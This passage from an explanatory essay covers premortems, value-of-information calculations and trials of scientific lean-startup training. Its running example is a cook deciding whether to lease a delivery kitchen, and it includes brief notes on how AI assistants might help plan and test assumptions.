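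But the cook has no team, and someone planning alone loses none of those gains by asking an assistant. They may also get a longer list than they would have written. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) offers a little support. It found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group. But the study had only 43 students, so it could have missed a real difference, and confidence isn't one of the gains Klein had in mind.

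The cook also loses what other people know. The man who spoke up about the laptops knew those laptops. An assistant knows what tends to go wrong with delivery kitchens, but it doesn't know that the council turned down the last tenant's extractor. It could suggest that the cook ask the landlord, a delivery driver and someone who once ran a similar business to imagine that the kitchen has closed and explain why. That would take an afternoon and recover some of what a team provides.

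There is some evidence that chatbots and colleagues affect people's judgement differently. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Nobody did a premortem, though, and because the study used only one share, the cautious group may have been partly lucky.

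Few experiments have directly studied premortems by AI. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's, and presented this as a first step. Such a comparison can show whether the two lists are alike, but not which is right.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts, including a premortem, on four models. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions about the near future, and the researchers checked the forecasts against events. They scored accuracy by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. The premortem prompt lowered scores of a little over 0.2 by 0.008, which could easily be chance. Forecasts were also slightly further from 50 percent with the premortem, at an average distance of 15.4 points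 instead of 13.4. People become more hesitant after a premortem, but these models didn't. They were 2024 models answering questions about world events, and newer ones might respond differently to a user's plan.

A more recent result is more encouraging. *SIMMER* (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 to foresee failures before it wrote a plan, and counted the failures in its plans for 100 tasks. The prompt removed an average of 1.48 failures per plan. Irreversible failures, the kind most like losing $40,000 on a kitchen, fell by about a third, from 0.55 per plan to 0.37. Unlike most studies of people, this one measured faults in the plans instead of reasons or confidence. However, the prompt was a set of structured checks, not Klein's exercise, and the model was improving its own plans. The cook's plan also depends on facts about one town, which foresight can't supply.

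Models may also be poor at predicting what their own judgements will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which factual questions would divide their forecasts of an event, then made many forecasts and found the questions that did. They used 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus and 11 prompts, including a premortem. After they grouped similar questions, 39.9 percent of the groups contained both predicted and actual ones, compared with the 70.9 percent expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The result is weak evidence about premortems in particular, because it pools all 11 prompts and the forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model hadn't seen. But if an assistant names one decisive reason for the kitchen's failure, the cook could reasonably ask it to start afresh several times and see whether it gives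 the same reason.

### From reasons to tests

In Klein's last step, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Product on Purpose also requires the user to give each major cause of failure a warning sign, a remedy, a person responsible and a rule for stopping. Its makers say that a premortem without this step comforts people but doesn't help them handle risk better. As with RAND's signposts, though, a warning sign may appear only after the cook has signed the lease.

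| Why the kitchen closed | What the cook could do before signing |
|---|---|
| Too few households subscribed | Leaflet 500 households, with a pass mark for deposits |
| Subscribers left after a month | Feed twenty households for two months from a rented kitchen |
| The council refused the extractor | Call the planning office |
| A supermarket launched cheap ready meals | Negotiate an earlier break clause |
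| The cook was ill for six weeks | Find someone who could take over |
| The marketing was poor | Nothing yet |

Only the first three reasons lead to tests. No trial this month will show what a supermarket will do next year or whether the cook will fall ill, so the cook can only limit the damage. The last reason, poor marketing, is too vague to act on. McDermott tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management", and an assistant could likewise ask what the cook would have seen if the marketing had been poor. If the cook says that people read the leaflet but didn't understand what they would get, the cook can show it to ten strangers and ask them to explain the offer.

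The cook can also do a premortem on the test. Behavioral Scientist's *The Study Premortem* recommends that researchers imagine an experiment finding no effect, and design it so that they could tell why. If 500 leaflets bring in four deposits, the cook won't know whether people dislike the food, the price or paying a stranger in advance. The cook could ask for a deposit on half the leaflets and offer payment on delivery on the other half. If the second half brings in many more orders, the deposit may be putting people off, although some of those orders will come from people who never pay.

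That still leaves three tests. One would take a phone call, another two weeks and the third two months. The premortem gave the cook the reasons for failure that these tests would check, but no estimate of how likely each reason is or how much the cook would gain by checking it.

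## When is a test worth its cost?

A test is worth running if one of its results would change what someone does, and if the change gains them more on average than the test costs. Decision theorists call this average gain the *value of information*. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out techniques for applying probability and utility theory to practical sampling problems. In 1966 Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. According to *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), both works define the value of information as the expected payoff with the information minus the expected payoff without it.

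### The leaflets in dollars

Suppose that the meal-delivery kitchen either finds its 120 households or doesn't. If it does, the cook gains $60,000 over the life of the lease. If it doesn't, the cook loses the whole $40,000, which rounds up the figure used earlier for ranking. Walking away gains and loses nothing. The cook thinks the chance of enough demand is 50 percent, so signing the lease today is worth

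0.5 × $60,000 − 0.5 × $40,000 = $10,000

on average. Signing beats walking away as long as the chance of enough demand is above 40 percent, because at 40 percent the expected gain (0.4 × $60,000) equals the expected loss (0.6 × $40,000).

Now suppose the leaflets cost $600, and the deposits reach the pass mark 80 percent of the time if there is enough demand and 20 percent of the time if there isn't. Out of 100 cooks in this position, 50 have enough demand, and 40 of them pass. Of the other 50, 10 pass. So 50 cooks pass, and 40 of them (80 percent) have enough demand. Of the 50 who fail, 10 (20 percent) have enough demand.

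A cook who passes should sign, since signing is then worth an average of 0.8 × $60,000 − 0.2 × $40,000 = $40,000. A cook who fails should walk away, since signing would lose $20,000 on average. Half of the cooks pass, so the plan is worth $20,000 with the test, compared with $10,000 without it. The value of information is therefore $10,000, or $9,400 after paying for the leaflets.

That is an average, and the test makes some cooks worse off. Compared with signing straight away, it saves 40 of the 100 cooks $40,000 each, makes 10 miss a success worth $60,000, and changes nothing for the other 50. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) distinguishes what a piece of data turns out to be worth from its expected value, which is all anyone can know when deciding whether to buy it.

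If the cook could know for certain whether there was enough demand, they would sign only in the good half of cases, and the plan would be worth $30,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $20,000, and no test of demand can be worth more. A test that costs much less than this may still not be worth buying. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the example of an oil company that can buy a $2 million seismic survey before drilling. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million. By Bickel's formulas, the survey is worth only about $0.8 million, or $1.3 million after allowing for the company's dislike of risk, so the company shouldn't buy it. The survey is worth less than half as much as perfect information even though its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value.

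People may also hope that a test will make the plan look better. *What to expect when you're prospecting* (Peel and Brooks, 2015) describes this as a common belief among people who search for oil, and points out that the laws of probability rule it out. The cook is equally likely to end up 80 percent or 20 percent confident, which averages to the 50 percent they started with. A cook who expects the leaflets to be encouraging on balance should already be more than 50 percent confident.

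### Results that can't change the decision

Suppose the cook asks a friend instead, and that a friend would say "yes, people will love it" 95 percent of the time if there is enough demand and 93 percent of the time if there isn't. A "yes" would raise the cook's estimate of the chance of enough demand only from 50 percent to 50.5, and a "no" would lower it to about 42. Both are above the break-even point of 40 percent, so the cook should sign whatever the friend says, and asking has no value even though it is free.

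The *likelihood ratio* of a result gives a quick way to see this. It is the probability of the result if the assumption is true, divided by its probability if the assumption is false, and it measures the result's diagnosticity. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Passing the leaflet test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1. Failing it has a ratio of one quarter. The break-even chance of 40 percent equals odds of 2 to 3, so a cook who starts at even odds would stop only after a result with a ratio below two thirds. The friend's "no" has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.07, or about 0.71, which is slightly too high.

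If the cook had started at 48 percent instead of 50, a "no" would have changed the decision. But the question would have been worth only about $16, because someone so close to break-even loses little by choosing wrongly. For the cook who started at 50 percent, asking two friends would be worth about $23, provided the friends judged independently and weren't both being polite.

Scientists often label likelihood ratios by strength. On the scale that Mayo reproduces from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a ratio between 3 and 10 is "moderate" evidence, and "strong" evidence starts at 10. A pass on the leaflet test is only moderate evidence, yet the test is worth $10,000, so an assistant that required strong evidence would reject a good test.

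### The most informative test may not be the most valuable

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure that doesn't involve money, now called *expected information gain*. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a claim has probability *p*, its entropy in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when the chance is 50 percent, 0.72 bits when it is 80 or 20 percent, and zero when the outcome is certain. The leaflets would move the cook from 50 percent to either 80 or 20 percent, so they are expected to remove 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Asking the friend is expected to remove about 0.001 bits. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to train language models to ask better questions.

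Lindley meant his measure of information for experiments that aim to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions, and it can mislead someone who has a decision to make. Suppose the cook asks households to pay for a whole year in advance. This test never passes if there isn't enough demand, but it passes only half the time if there is, because many people who would happily subscribe won't pay a stranger that far ahead.

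| Test | Passes if there is enough demand | Passes if there isn't | Expected information gain | Value if failure loses $40,000 | Value if failure loses $120,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask a friend | 95% | 93% | 0.001 bits | $0 | $0 |
| Leaflets asking for a deposit | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Leaflets asking for a year's payment | 50% | 0% | 0.31 bits | $5,000 | $15,000 |

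Asking for a year's payment gives the cook more information than asking for a deposit, but is worth half as much. A pass makes the cook certain that the plan is good, but they would have signed without the test. Half of good plans fail the test, and the cook then walks away from them. If the kitchen would lose $120,000 instead, asking for a year's payment is worth more than asking for a deposit. Without a test, that cook should walk away, so they gain a lot from a result that makes signing safe.

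Some tests are better than others whatever the stakes. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when this is so, and *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) treats his research as the start of the formal study of the subject. One test is better than another for every decision if adding random noise to the first test's results could reproduce the second's. The cook could reproduce the friend's answers by saying "yes" 96 percent of the time after a pass on the deposit test and 92 percent after a failure, so the only reason to prefer asking the friend is to save money. Adding noise to the deposit test can't reproduce the test with a year's payment, or the reverse, so the choice between those two depends on the stakes.

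Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the more informative of two equally expensive tests can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the other. His proof pairs a question that has two equally likely answers but little at stake with a more predictable question that has much more at stake. For the cook, the first might be whether subscribers prefer deliveries on Mondays or Thursdays. If both are equally likely, the answer removes one bit of uncertainty, but it is worth only $150 if a wrong guess would cost $300 to fix. A call to the planning office about the extractor removes 0.47 bits if the chance of refusal is 10 percent, and is worth $3,600 if a refusal would cost $36,000.

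Information gain and value do coincide for someone whose job is to state a probability and whose penalty is the logarithm of the chance they gave to what happened. That describes some forecasters, but not a person deciding whether to sign a lease. Tuisov also proves a more useful result for an assistant, which is that a test with little information can't be worth much:

value of information ≤ largest possible loss from a wrong choice × √(information gain / 2)

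with the gain in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The worst mistake open to the cook is missing a $60,000 success, so the friend's opinion can't be worth more than about $1,270. Its actual value is zero, so the limit is loose, but it is enough to rule out weak tests that cost thousands.

### Setting the pass mark

Suppose 500 leaflets bring in an average of 18 deposits in a town with enough demand and 12 in a town without it, and that the actual number varies by chance around those averages (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of this kind). The cook's choice of pass mark then determines how often each kind of town passes, which is where the 80 and 20 percent come from.

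| Pass mark | Passes if there is enough demand | Passes if there isn't | Value before paying $600 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 deposits | 98% | 76% | $4,400 |
| 14 deposits | 86% | 32% | $9,400 |
| 15 deposits | 79% | 23% | $9,200 |
| 20 deposits | 35% | 2% | $50 |

A pass mark of 15 deposits gives roughly the 80 and 20 percent used above. The best mark is 14, the smallest number of deposits with a likelihood ratio above two thirds. With a mark of 20, so many good plans fail that the test is worth almost nothing. The mark should be higher for a cook with more to lose and lower for one with more to gain.

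The table also shows what the cook loses by choosing the mark after seeing the result. Suppose 11 deposits come in, which should lower the chance of enough demand to about 18 percent. The cook wants the kitchen, decides that ten or more is promising, and signs. A cook who would do this is in effect using a mark of 10, and loses more than half of the test's value. A cook who would sign after any result gets no value from the test.

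Mayo also measures a test's *severity*. When the data agree with a claim, this is the probability that they would have fitted the claim less well if it were false. With 20 deposits, the claim that there is enough demand passes with a severity of 98 percent, because a town without enough demand would yield fewer than 20 deposits 98 percent of the time. The severity is 77 percent with 15 deposits and 7 percent with a friend's "yes".

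Severity and likelihood ratios can give different impressions of the same result. Fifteen deposits lie halfway between the two averages, so exactly 15 is almost as likely in one kind of town as in the other, and its likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The severity is higher because it includes all the lower counts a weak town could have produced. Whichever measure the cook prefers, they should look at the number of deposits as well as whether it reached the mark. A cook with 15 deposits should still sign, but shouldn't feel much surer than before. Severity can't settle the decision alone, because it leaves out the starting odds and the money at stake. Mayo treats what to do next as a separate question.

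Choosing which result to count after seeing the data causes the same trouble. Mayo describes a medical researcher whose trial finds no benefit, and who then searches the patients by age, sex and so on until some group seems to have improved. The cook might do the same with streets: if each of ten streets has a 10 percent chance of looking promising by luck, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. The cook can reasonably treat a promising street as a new idea, but needs fresh leaflets to test it.

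### When the test is at fault

A poor response may be due to the leaflet rather than the plan, which is the Duhem-Quine problem again. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the leaflet doesn't work at all, perhaps because it looks like junk mail, so the test fails regardless of demand. The test now passes 60 percent of the time with enough demand and 15 percent of the time without it.

A pass still has a likelihood ratio of 4, because a leaflet that nobody reads can't produce a pass. A failure now only lowers the chance of enough demand to 32 percent, instead of 20, and there is a 40 percent chance that the test failed because nobody read the leaflet. The value of the test falls from $10,000 to $5,000.

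The cook can recover half of that loss by checking the leaflet separately. If phoning a dozen households showed for certain whether people had read it and understood the offer, the calls would be worth $2,500. Mayo likewise wants investigators to check a statistical test's assumptions separately from the claim being tested. Even a town without enough demand should produce about 12 deposits. The chance of getting none is about six in a million, so a cook who gets none should first check whether anyone delivered the leaflets.

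Scientists face the same difficulty, since every instrument relies on a theory of how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's reply that some observations survive changes in the theory. People kept trusting what they saw through microscopes after Ernst Abbe changed the explanation of how microscopes work. A planner can get some of the same reassurance by using two tests that would go wrong for different reasons. A leaflet test might fail because the leaflets are bad, and a market stall because it rains, but if both fail, the most likely common cause is that people don't want the meals.

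### Running many small tests

People are tempted to run many tests when each takes little time or money, and an assistant can propose five as easily as one. Suppose a plan rests on five true assumptions, and each test independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly failing the assumption it checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so a user who gave up at the first failure would abandon about two-thirds of sound plans like this one.

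Statisticians can limit the overall chance of a false alarm by making each test harder to fail. With the Bonferroni correction, one of the methods Mayo mentions, the cook would divide the 20 percent among the five tests and allow each a false alarm rate of 4 percent, but the tests would then miss more real faults. It is often better to run fewer tests, starting with the most valuable, and to treat a failure as a reason to investigate further before abandoning the plan.

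Repeating a test until it passes causes the opposite error. A town without enough demand passes the leaflet test 20 percent of the time, but passes at least once in three attempts 49 percent of the time. Mayo discusses an extreme version from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a researcher who keeps adding data until the result looks significant is certain to reach that point eventually, even when there is no real effect.

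Counting every result helps. If the cook fails twice and then passes, the likelihood ratios multiply to ¼ × ¼ × 4 = ¼, and the chance of enough demand is 20 percent, the same as after a single failure. Mayo grants that likelihood ratios limit error in the special case where two exact claims are fixed in advance and one of them is true. The chance of a result that favours the false claim by a factor of 16 is then at most 1 in 16. She adds that this guarantee disappears if people choose their claims after seeing the data.

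Repeating a test can also be pointless. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) includes an exercise in which a second, independent reading of the same signal has no value. After a pass, a second run would likewise be worth nothing to the cook, because a failure would only bring them back to 50 percent, and they would still sign. After a failure, a second run would be worth $3,200, since a pass would bring them back up to 50 percent. That assumes the second run won't fail for the same reason as the first, so the cook should change the leaflet before trying again.

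### How much do the invented numbers matter?

The cook might fairly object that the whole calculation rests on guesses, including the 50 percent chance of enough demand. The answer is to change the guesses and see when the advice changes.

The leaflets are worth more than $600 for any starting chance between about 15 and 71 percent. They are worth most, $14,400, to a cook who starts at exactly 40 percent and is indifferent between signing and walking away. Bickel proves that imperfect information compares best with perfect information at that point of indifference. An assistant can therefore suggest the leaflets without knowing whether the chance is 35 percent or 60, as long as the cook isn't nearly sure either way.

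The other estimates have a similar margin for error. If only one estimate changes, the leaflets are still worth their cost when failure would lose as little as $16,500, when success would gain as much as $154,000, or when a town without enough demand would pass the test 65 percent of the time instead of 20.

But moderate errors in two estimates can together reverse the advice. If the cook starts at 60 percent and the test is right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, its value falls to $400, and the cook should skip it. If the test is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worth nothing even to a cook who starts at 50. A test's accuracy is also the hardest number to estimate. Bickel observes that an oil company may easily calculate the value of perfect information about a reservoir but struggle to value an actual test. He says this difficulty greatly limits the use of such calculations.

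A more accurate test can be worthwhile even when someone is already confident. *Estimating the Value of Geophysics* argues that seismic data can be well worth buying where 75 to 80 percent of wells already succeed. If the cook were 80 percent confident of success, the cook would sign even after failing the leaflet test, so the leaflets would be worthless. But a test that was right 95 percent of the time would be worth $5,200.

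The calculation also treats losing $40,000 as four times as bad as losing $10,000, which is wrong for someone whose savings are $40,000. In Bickel's example, the oil company's dislike of risk raises the value of perfect information from $3.96 million to $4.90 million. The cook would probably gain more from a test for the same reason, but greater caution doesn't always make information more valuable. Someone so cautious that they would walk away in any case may get less from a test than someone bolder.

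### When to skip the test

If an action is cheap and easy to undo, doing it is usually the best test. Suppose the cook wonders whether subscribers would like a Thai curry, thinks the odds are even, and would waste $80 of ingredients if they didn't. Knowing the answer in advance is worth at most $40, so the cook should just make the curry, and an assistant that proposed a survey would waste the cook's time.

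Waiting for a result can also cost more than the result is worth. If another tenant might take the premises during the two weeks of leafleting, and nowhere else would do, the cook should sign at once when the chance of losing them is above 47 percent and test first when it is lower. The cook may also be able to pay the landlord to hold the premises, which would be worth up to $6,000 if the chance of losing them is 30 percent.

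Sometimes a test does damage. Tuisov proves that free information never makes a decision worse on average, because people can always ignore it. But the proof applies only when getting the information doesn't change the situation, and 500 leaflets might change it. A rival could read one and open first. If that reduced a successful kitchen's gain from $60,000 to $35,000, the cook would do better to sign without testing. Households that paid a deposit and got it back might also be slower to trust the cook again.

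These sums count only the cook's own money, so an assistant has to rule out tests that endanger other people before it calculates anything. For example, the cook could find out whether the kitchen keeps nuts out of its nut-free meals by selling them to people with allergies and waiting for complaints. That would be quick and cheap, and might even seem worthwhile if only the cook's money were counted.

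## Do founders who test their assumptions do better?

The cook's leaflet test is worth $10,000 only if the cook runs it properly and acts on the result. Real founders might test something trivial, explain away a bad result, or drop a good idea because of a poor leaflet. Since 2016, management researchers have been teaching founders to test their assumptions and tracking how their businesses do.

Entrepreneurs often fail to take even the cheapest steps to learn what their ideas are worth, according to a nationally representative survey by Bennett and Chatterji cited in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024).

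The best-known remedy is *lean startup*, a method that Eric Ries, a software engineer, and Steve Blank, who teaches entrepreneurship, popularised in the early 2010s. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*. The founder writes down beliefs about customers, costs, sales channels and so on in a nine-box chart called a "business model canvas", then turns each belief into a hypothesis with a measurable expected result. The founder ranks the hypotheses by importance and by how much is already known, and tests them quickly through interviews or a minimum viable product. After each round, the founder carries on, changes course (a *pivot*) or stops. For the cook, a minimum viable product would be feeding twenty households from a rented kitchen.

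### The first trial

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, ran a randomised trial with 116 early-stage Italian startups. Founders in both groups attended ten sessions over four months and learned the lean startup basics, including how to interview customers and run experiments. One group also learned a "scientific approach", which required them to explain why their idea should work, derive predictions from the explanation and test them rigorously. According to one of the researchers, writing in INSEAD Knowledge (*Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*), this group also learned to set decision rules before starting an experiment.

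The comparison group learned to test too. The trial therefore compares disciplined testing with testing however the founder likes, and can't show how either compares with no testing.

Over 14 months, 24 of the 59 startups in the scientific group closed, compared with 20 of the 57 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nineteen startups in the scientific group changed course, compared with 11 in the other. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Gambardella, 2018), a set of conference slides, lists 26 changes against 12, apparently because some startups changed course twice and both changes were counted. Average revenue reached €7,800 in the scientific group and €900 in the other. The medians were much closer, at €1,300 and €500, so a few startups probably account for most of the difference in averages.

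One startup in the scientific group, MiMoto, planned to rent sturdy electric scooters to students in Milan. Its founders let 600 students each try one of ten models, chosen at random, and asked whether they would use a sharing service. Most thought public transport was cheaper and just as convenient. The founders switched to lighter scooters for young professionals and later signed up more than 70,000 users.

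The founders tried to falsify the critical assumption in their plan and acted on the result. However, the researchers picked this success story from 59 startups, and the testing wasn't especially quick. INSEAD Knowledge reports that it delayed the launch by two years.

### Three more trials

For their 2024 paper, Camuffo and colleagues added trials in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. The London trial also admitted more established small firms. Both groups again learned the same tools, and each instructor taught both. The table shows the estimated effect of the scientific training. An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the training did nothing.

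| Trial | Firms | Share that stopped | Changes of course per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26* | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points* | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254* |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points* | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points* | −0.05 | +€6,999* |

The clearest result is that trained founders were ten percentage points more likely to stop. That is a large effect, since about a third of all the firms stopped during the trials. Trained founders also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier.

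The revenue result is less certain. The average firm earned €15,753, but one earned nearly €1.5 million, and a few such firms can change an average substantially. Weighted by number of firms, the London trial accounts for about 60 percent of the overall gain, although its own result could be due to chance. Novelli and Spina (2024) analysed what appears to be the same trial in *Making business model decisions like scientists*. They used the logarithm of revenue, which gives less weight to the biggest earners, and found no clear average effect.

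Revenue is also a poor measure of a test's benefit. The leaflet test doubles the average value of the cook's plan, yet cooks who ran it would open half as many kitchens as cooks who signed straight away, and would have fewer successes and less revenue. The trials didn't measure the losses founders avoided by stopping, so they may miss much of the benefit. If revenue did rise even though more founders stopped, some founders probably found a better version of their business.

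### More changes of course, or fewer?

The researchers have reported three different results on whether trained founders change course more often. In the 2020 paper, they did. In the replication's working paper, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, they changed course less. In the published replication, trained founders made about as many changes on average as the others, but training raised the share of firms that changed course exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the share that did so more than twice by 3.7 points. Only major changes to what a firm offered, or to whom, were counted.

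The first shift is easy to understand, because few firms in the 2016 trial changed course more than once, so that trial could hardly have shown that training reduces repeated changes. The second shift is a change in how the researchers described the pattern. It can't be due to new firms, because the working paper and the published version cover the same number of firms in four trials.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the published pattern with a simple model. A founder commits to an idea if its chance of success seems higher than a threshold. Otherwise the founder switches to another idea that might pass, or stops if none seems likely to pass. Training could raise the threshold, because founders become more aware of how their reasoning might be wrong. It could also help them rank their ideas, so that they try the best ones first. After one change, the remaining ideas look worse, so a trained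 founder stops where an untrained one would try another.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and they call for a more direct test. Only 6 percent of the firms changed course more than twice, so the evidence for that part of the pattern comes from fewer than 50 firms. If it holds up, an assistant shouldn't respond to every failed test by suggesting another business. A cook who has failed with family dinners, office lunches and party food may do better to stop than to try a fourth idea.

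### Did founders stop the right projects?

Stopping more often is an improvement only if founders were stopping too rarely. Gambardella gives the example of a founder who knows nothing and turns down half of all ideas. Better information should make this founder turn down more ideas if 80 percent of them are bad, and fewer if 80 percent are good. He expected better-informed founders to stop more often because about 84 percent of American startups fail within seven years. But a course that only made founders pessimistic would also make them stop more often, just as a premortem can lower confidence in good and bad plans alike.

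Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, tried to distinguish between these explanations using the 2017 Milan trial and the Turin trial, whose 382 founders had no revenue at the start. After 66 weeks, 45.3 percent of trained founders had stopped, compared with 31.8 percent of the others. Trained founders had also lowered their estimates of their projects' value earlier.

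The researchers first asked whether trained founders were abandoning better projects. Among projects that stopped, 1.2 percent in the trained group and 1.6 percent in the other had received outside funding, but that was only one project in each group, so the similarity means little. Two consultants also scored the founders' original pitches without knowing who had received which training, and the pitches that trained founders later abandoned scored no higher. But the consultants didn't give clearly higher scores to projects that later got funding either, so they may not have been good at recognising promising projects.

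Later outcomes are better evidence. About five years after the training, 75.8 percent of the trained founders' original projects had ended, compared with 81.8 percent of the other founders'. Slightly more of the trained group's projects had therefore survived, when fewer should have if the course had made founders abandon many good ones. Many of the projects that trained founders stopped early would probably have ended anyway, after taking up more of their time. Trained founders had also turned 18.9 percent of their projects into ventures, compared with 12.5 percent for the others, though this gap is only borderline evidence of an effect.

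Among all projects that entered the trial, about 11.6 percent in the trained group had outside funding, compared with about 7.3 percent in the other group, and the difference could be chance. Among projects still active at the end, the gap was wider, at 20.2 percent compared with 9.9 percent. But trained founders had dropped more projects by then, so the remaining projects in the two groups aren't comparable.

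Trained founders also reported more new business ideas in the years after the course, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.48. Coali and colleagues take this as a sign that stopping early freed founders to look for other ideas. But seven trained founders reported more than four new projects each, while nobody in the comparison group reported more than three. Without those seven, the trained average would be about 0.6 at most. The researchers also reached 81 percent of the trained founders but only 67 percent of the comparison group, and founders with new projects to report may have been more willing to answer.

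When founders gave reasons for stopping, 29 percent of the trained group blamed problems with validating or developing the idea, compared with 19 percent of the others. This is consistent with tests changing their minds, but founders who have taken a course on validation may also be more likely to describe a failure in those terms.

### Founders who hadn't settled on a plan

In the London trial, founders had 21 hours of training, and researchers followed them until nine months after the course began. Before the course, the founders estimated how likely they were to change their business radically. Novelli and Spina treated a low estimate as a sign of a settled business model. They give the example of two fitness companies. One is still deciding whether to send trainers to people's homes, drive a gym around in a van or open small local gyms. The other has settled on gyms in containers and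 only has to work out the details.

At least in the short term, the training helped more settled firms and hurt less settled ones. Among firms of average settledness, trained firms earned 13 percent less than untrained ones. Among firms one standard deviation above the average, trained firms earned 38 percent more. By these estimates, the training raised revenue only for founders who put the chance of a radical change below about 37 percent.

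Trained founders with unsettled plans also became less certain about their future revenue. The researchers think these founders began to question everything at once, while similar founders in the other group pursued whatever opportunity came up. Founders with settled plans had fewer open choices and used the training to refine their plans. Neither confidence nor work experience explained the pattern. But the researchers were exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, and nine months is too short to tell whether the questioning helped founders later.

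The cook has chosen premises and is discussing a lease, so they look more like a founder with a settled plan. But the founders who gained seem to have left their main choices alone, whereas the assistant asks the cook to question whether to open the kitchen at all. The London results therefore don't show that such a challenge raises revenue. Its main benefit to the cook would be avoiding the loss of $40,000, which revenue doesn't measure. Someone still choosing between a restaurant, a food truck and a delivery kitchen could end up with more doubts and no plan if the assistant questioned all three. One test to help them choose would probably be more useful.

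### Quick evidence or a theory first?

The Italian and London trials taught founders both to form a theory and to test it, so they can't show which part helped. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two in a trial with 151 agribusiness entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Everyone received six half-day sessions over about three months. One group learned the lean startup approach of testing beliefs quickly with interviews, surveys and minimum viable products. The other learned to first write a "theory of value", an explanation of how the parts of the business benefit customers, and then test it.

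The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they stopped, but after 15 months the group that started with a theory had higher average revenue and profit. Its members also made more coordinated changes, altering a central part of the business together with the day-to-day operations that depended on it.

The researchers illustrate quick testing with an imaginary founder in Dar es Salaam who wants to sell bottled gas to households that cook with charcoal. The founder checks whether people mainly use charcoal, whether they know it harms their health, and who would buy gas. From at least ten interviews, the founder learns that families want to cook faster, while single people want cheap fuel. These findings are useful, but a founder who checks each belief separately may not notice how one affects another. If single people care most about price, for instance, a large cylinder paid for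 all at once may be the wrong product for them, even if they like gas.

The cook could also start with a theory. Suppose they believe households will subscribe because both parents work late and have no time to cook. Then streets with many working families should produce more deposits than streets with many retired people. If the numbers are the same, the cook has the wrong explanation, even if the total reaches the pass mark. If only the working families respond, the cook knows where to deliver the next leaflets. With only a pass mark, the cook would have a reason to continue or stop but little idea what to change.

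Felin, Gambardella, Stern and Zenger argued in a 2020 article that lean startup's preference for quick evidence does harm by steering founders towards small ideas that are easy to check and away from unusual ones. According to Coali and colleagues, the article compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, whereas a theory is like a torch that lets the founder search places nobody else has thought of. Coali and colleagues concede that evidence may be impossible to collect for ideas new to the world, in which case reasoning alone may work better.

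The objection is reasonable because customers may not know whether they want something they have never seen. Suppose an unusual meal service would pass the leaflet test only 30 percent of the time if enough households would eventually subscribe, and 10 percent of the time if they wouldn't. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, which is too close to 1 to stop a cook who starts at even odds, so the test has no value for the decision. A cook who gave up after a failure anyway would abandon 70 percent of the good unusual plans. An assistant should therefore ask how often a good version of the plan would fail the test, and look for a different test if it usually would.

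Lean startup's supporters can reply that the method is meant to help founders find a workable business, not just accept or reject their first idea, and that they can use a failed test to decide where to look next. A syllabus for Blank's course, published by EIX, describes a startup as an organisation searching for a business model, whereas an established company carries one out. In 2011 the US National Science Foundation adopted the course for I-Corps, its programme for turning research into companies. The official in charge praised it as a scientific method for startups, with the business model canvas as the laboratory notebook.

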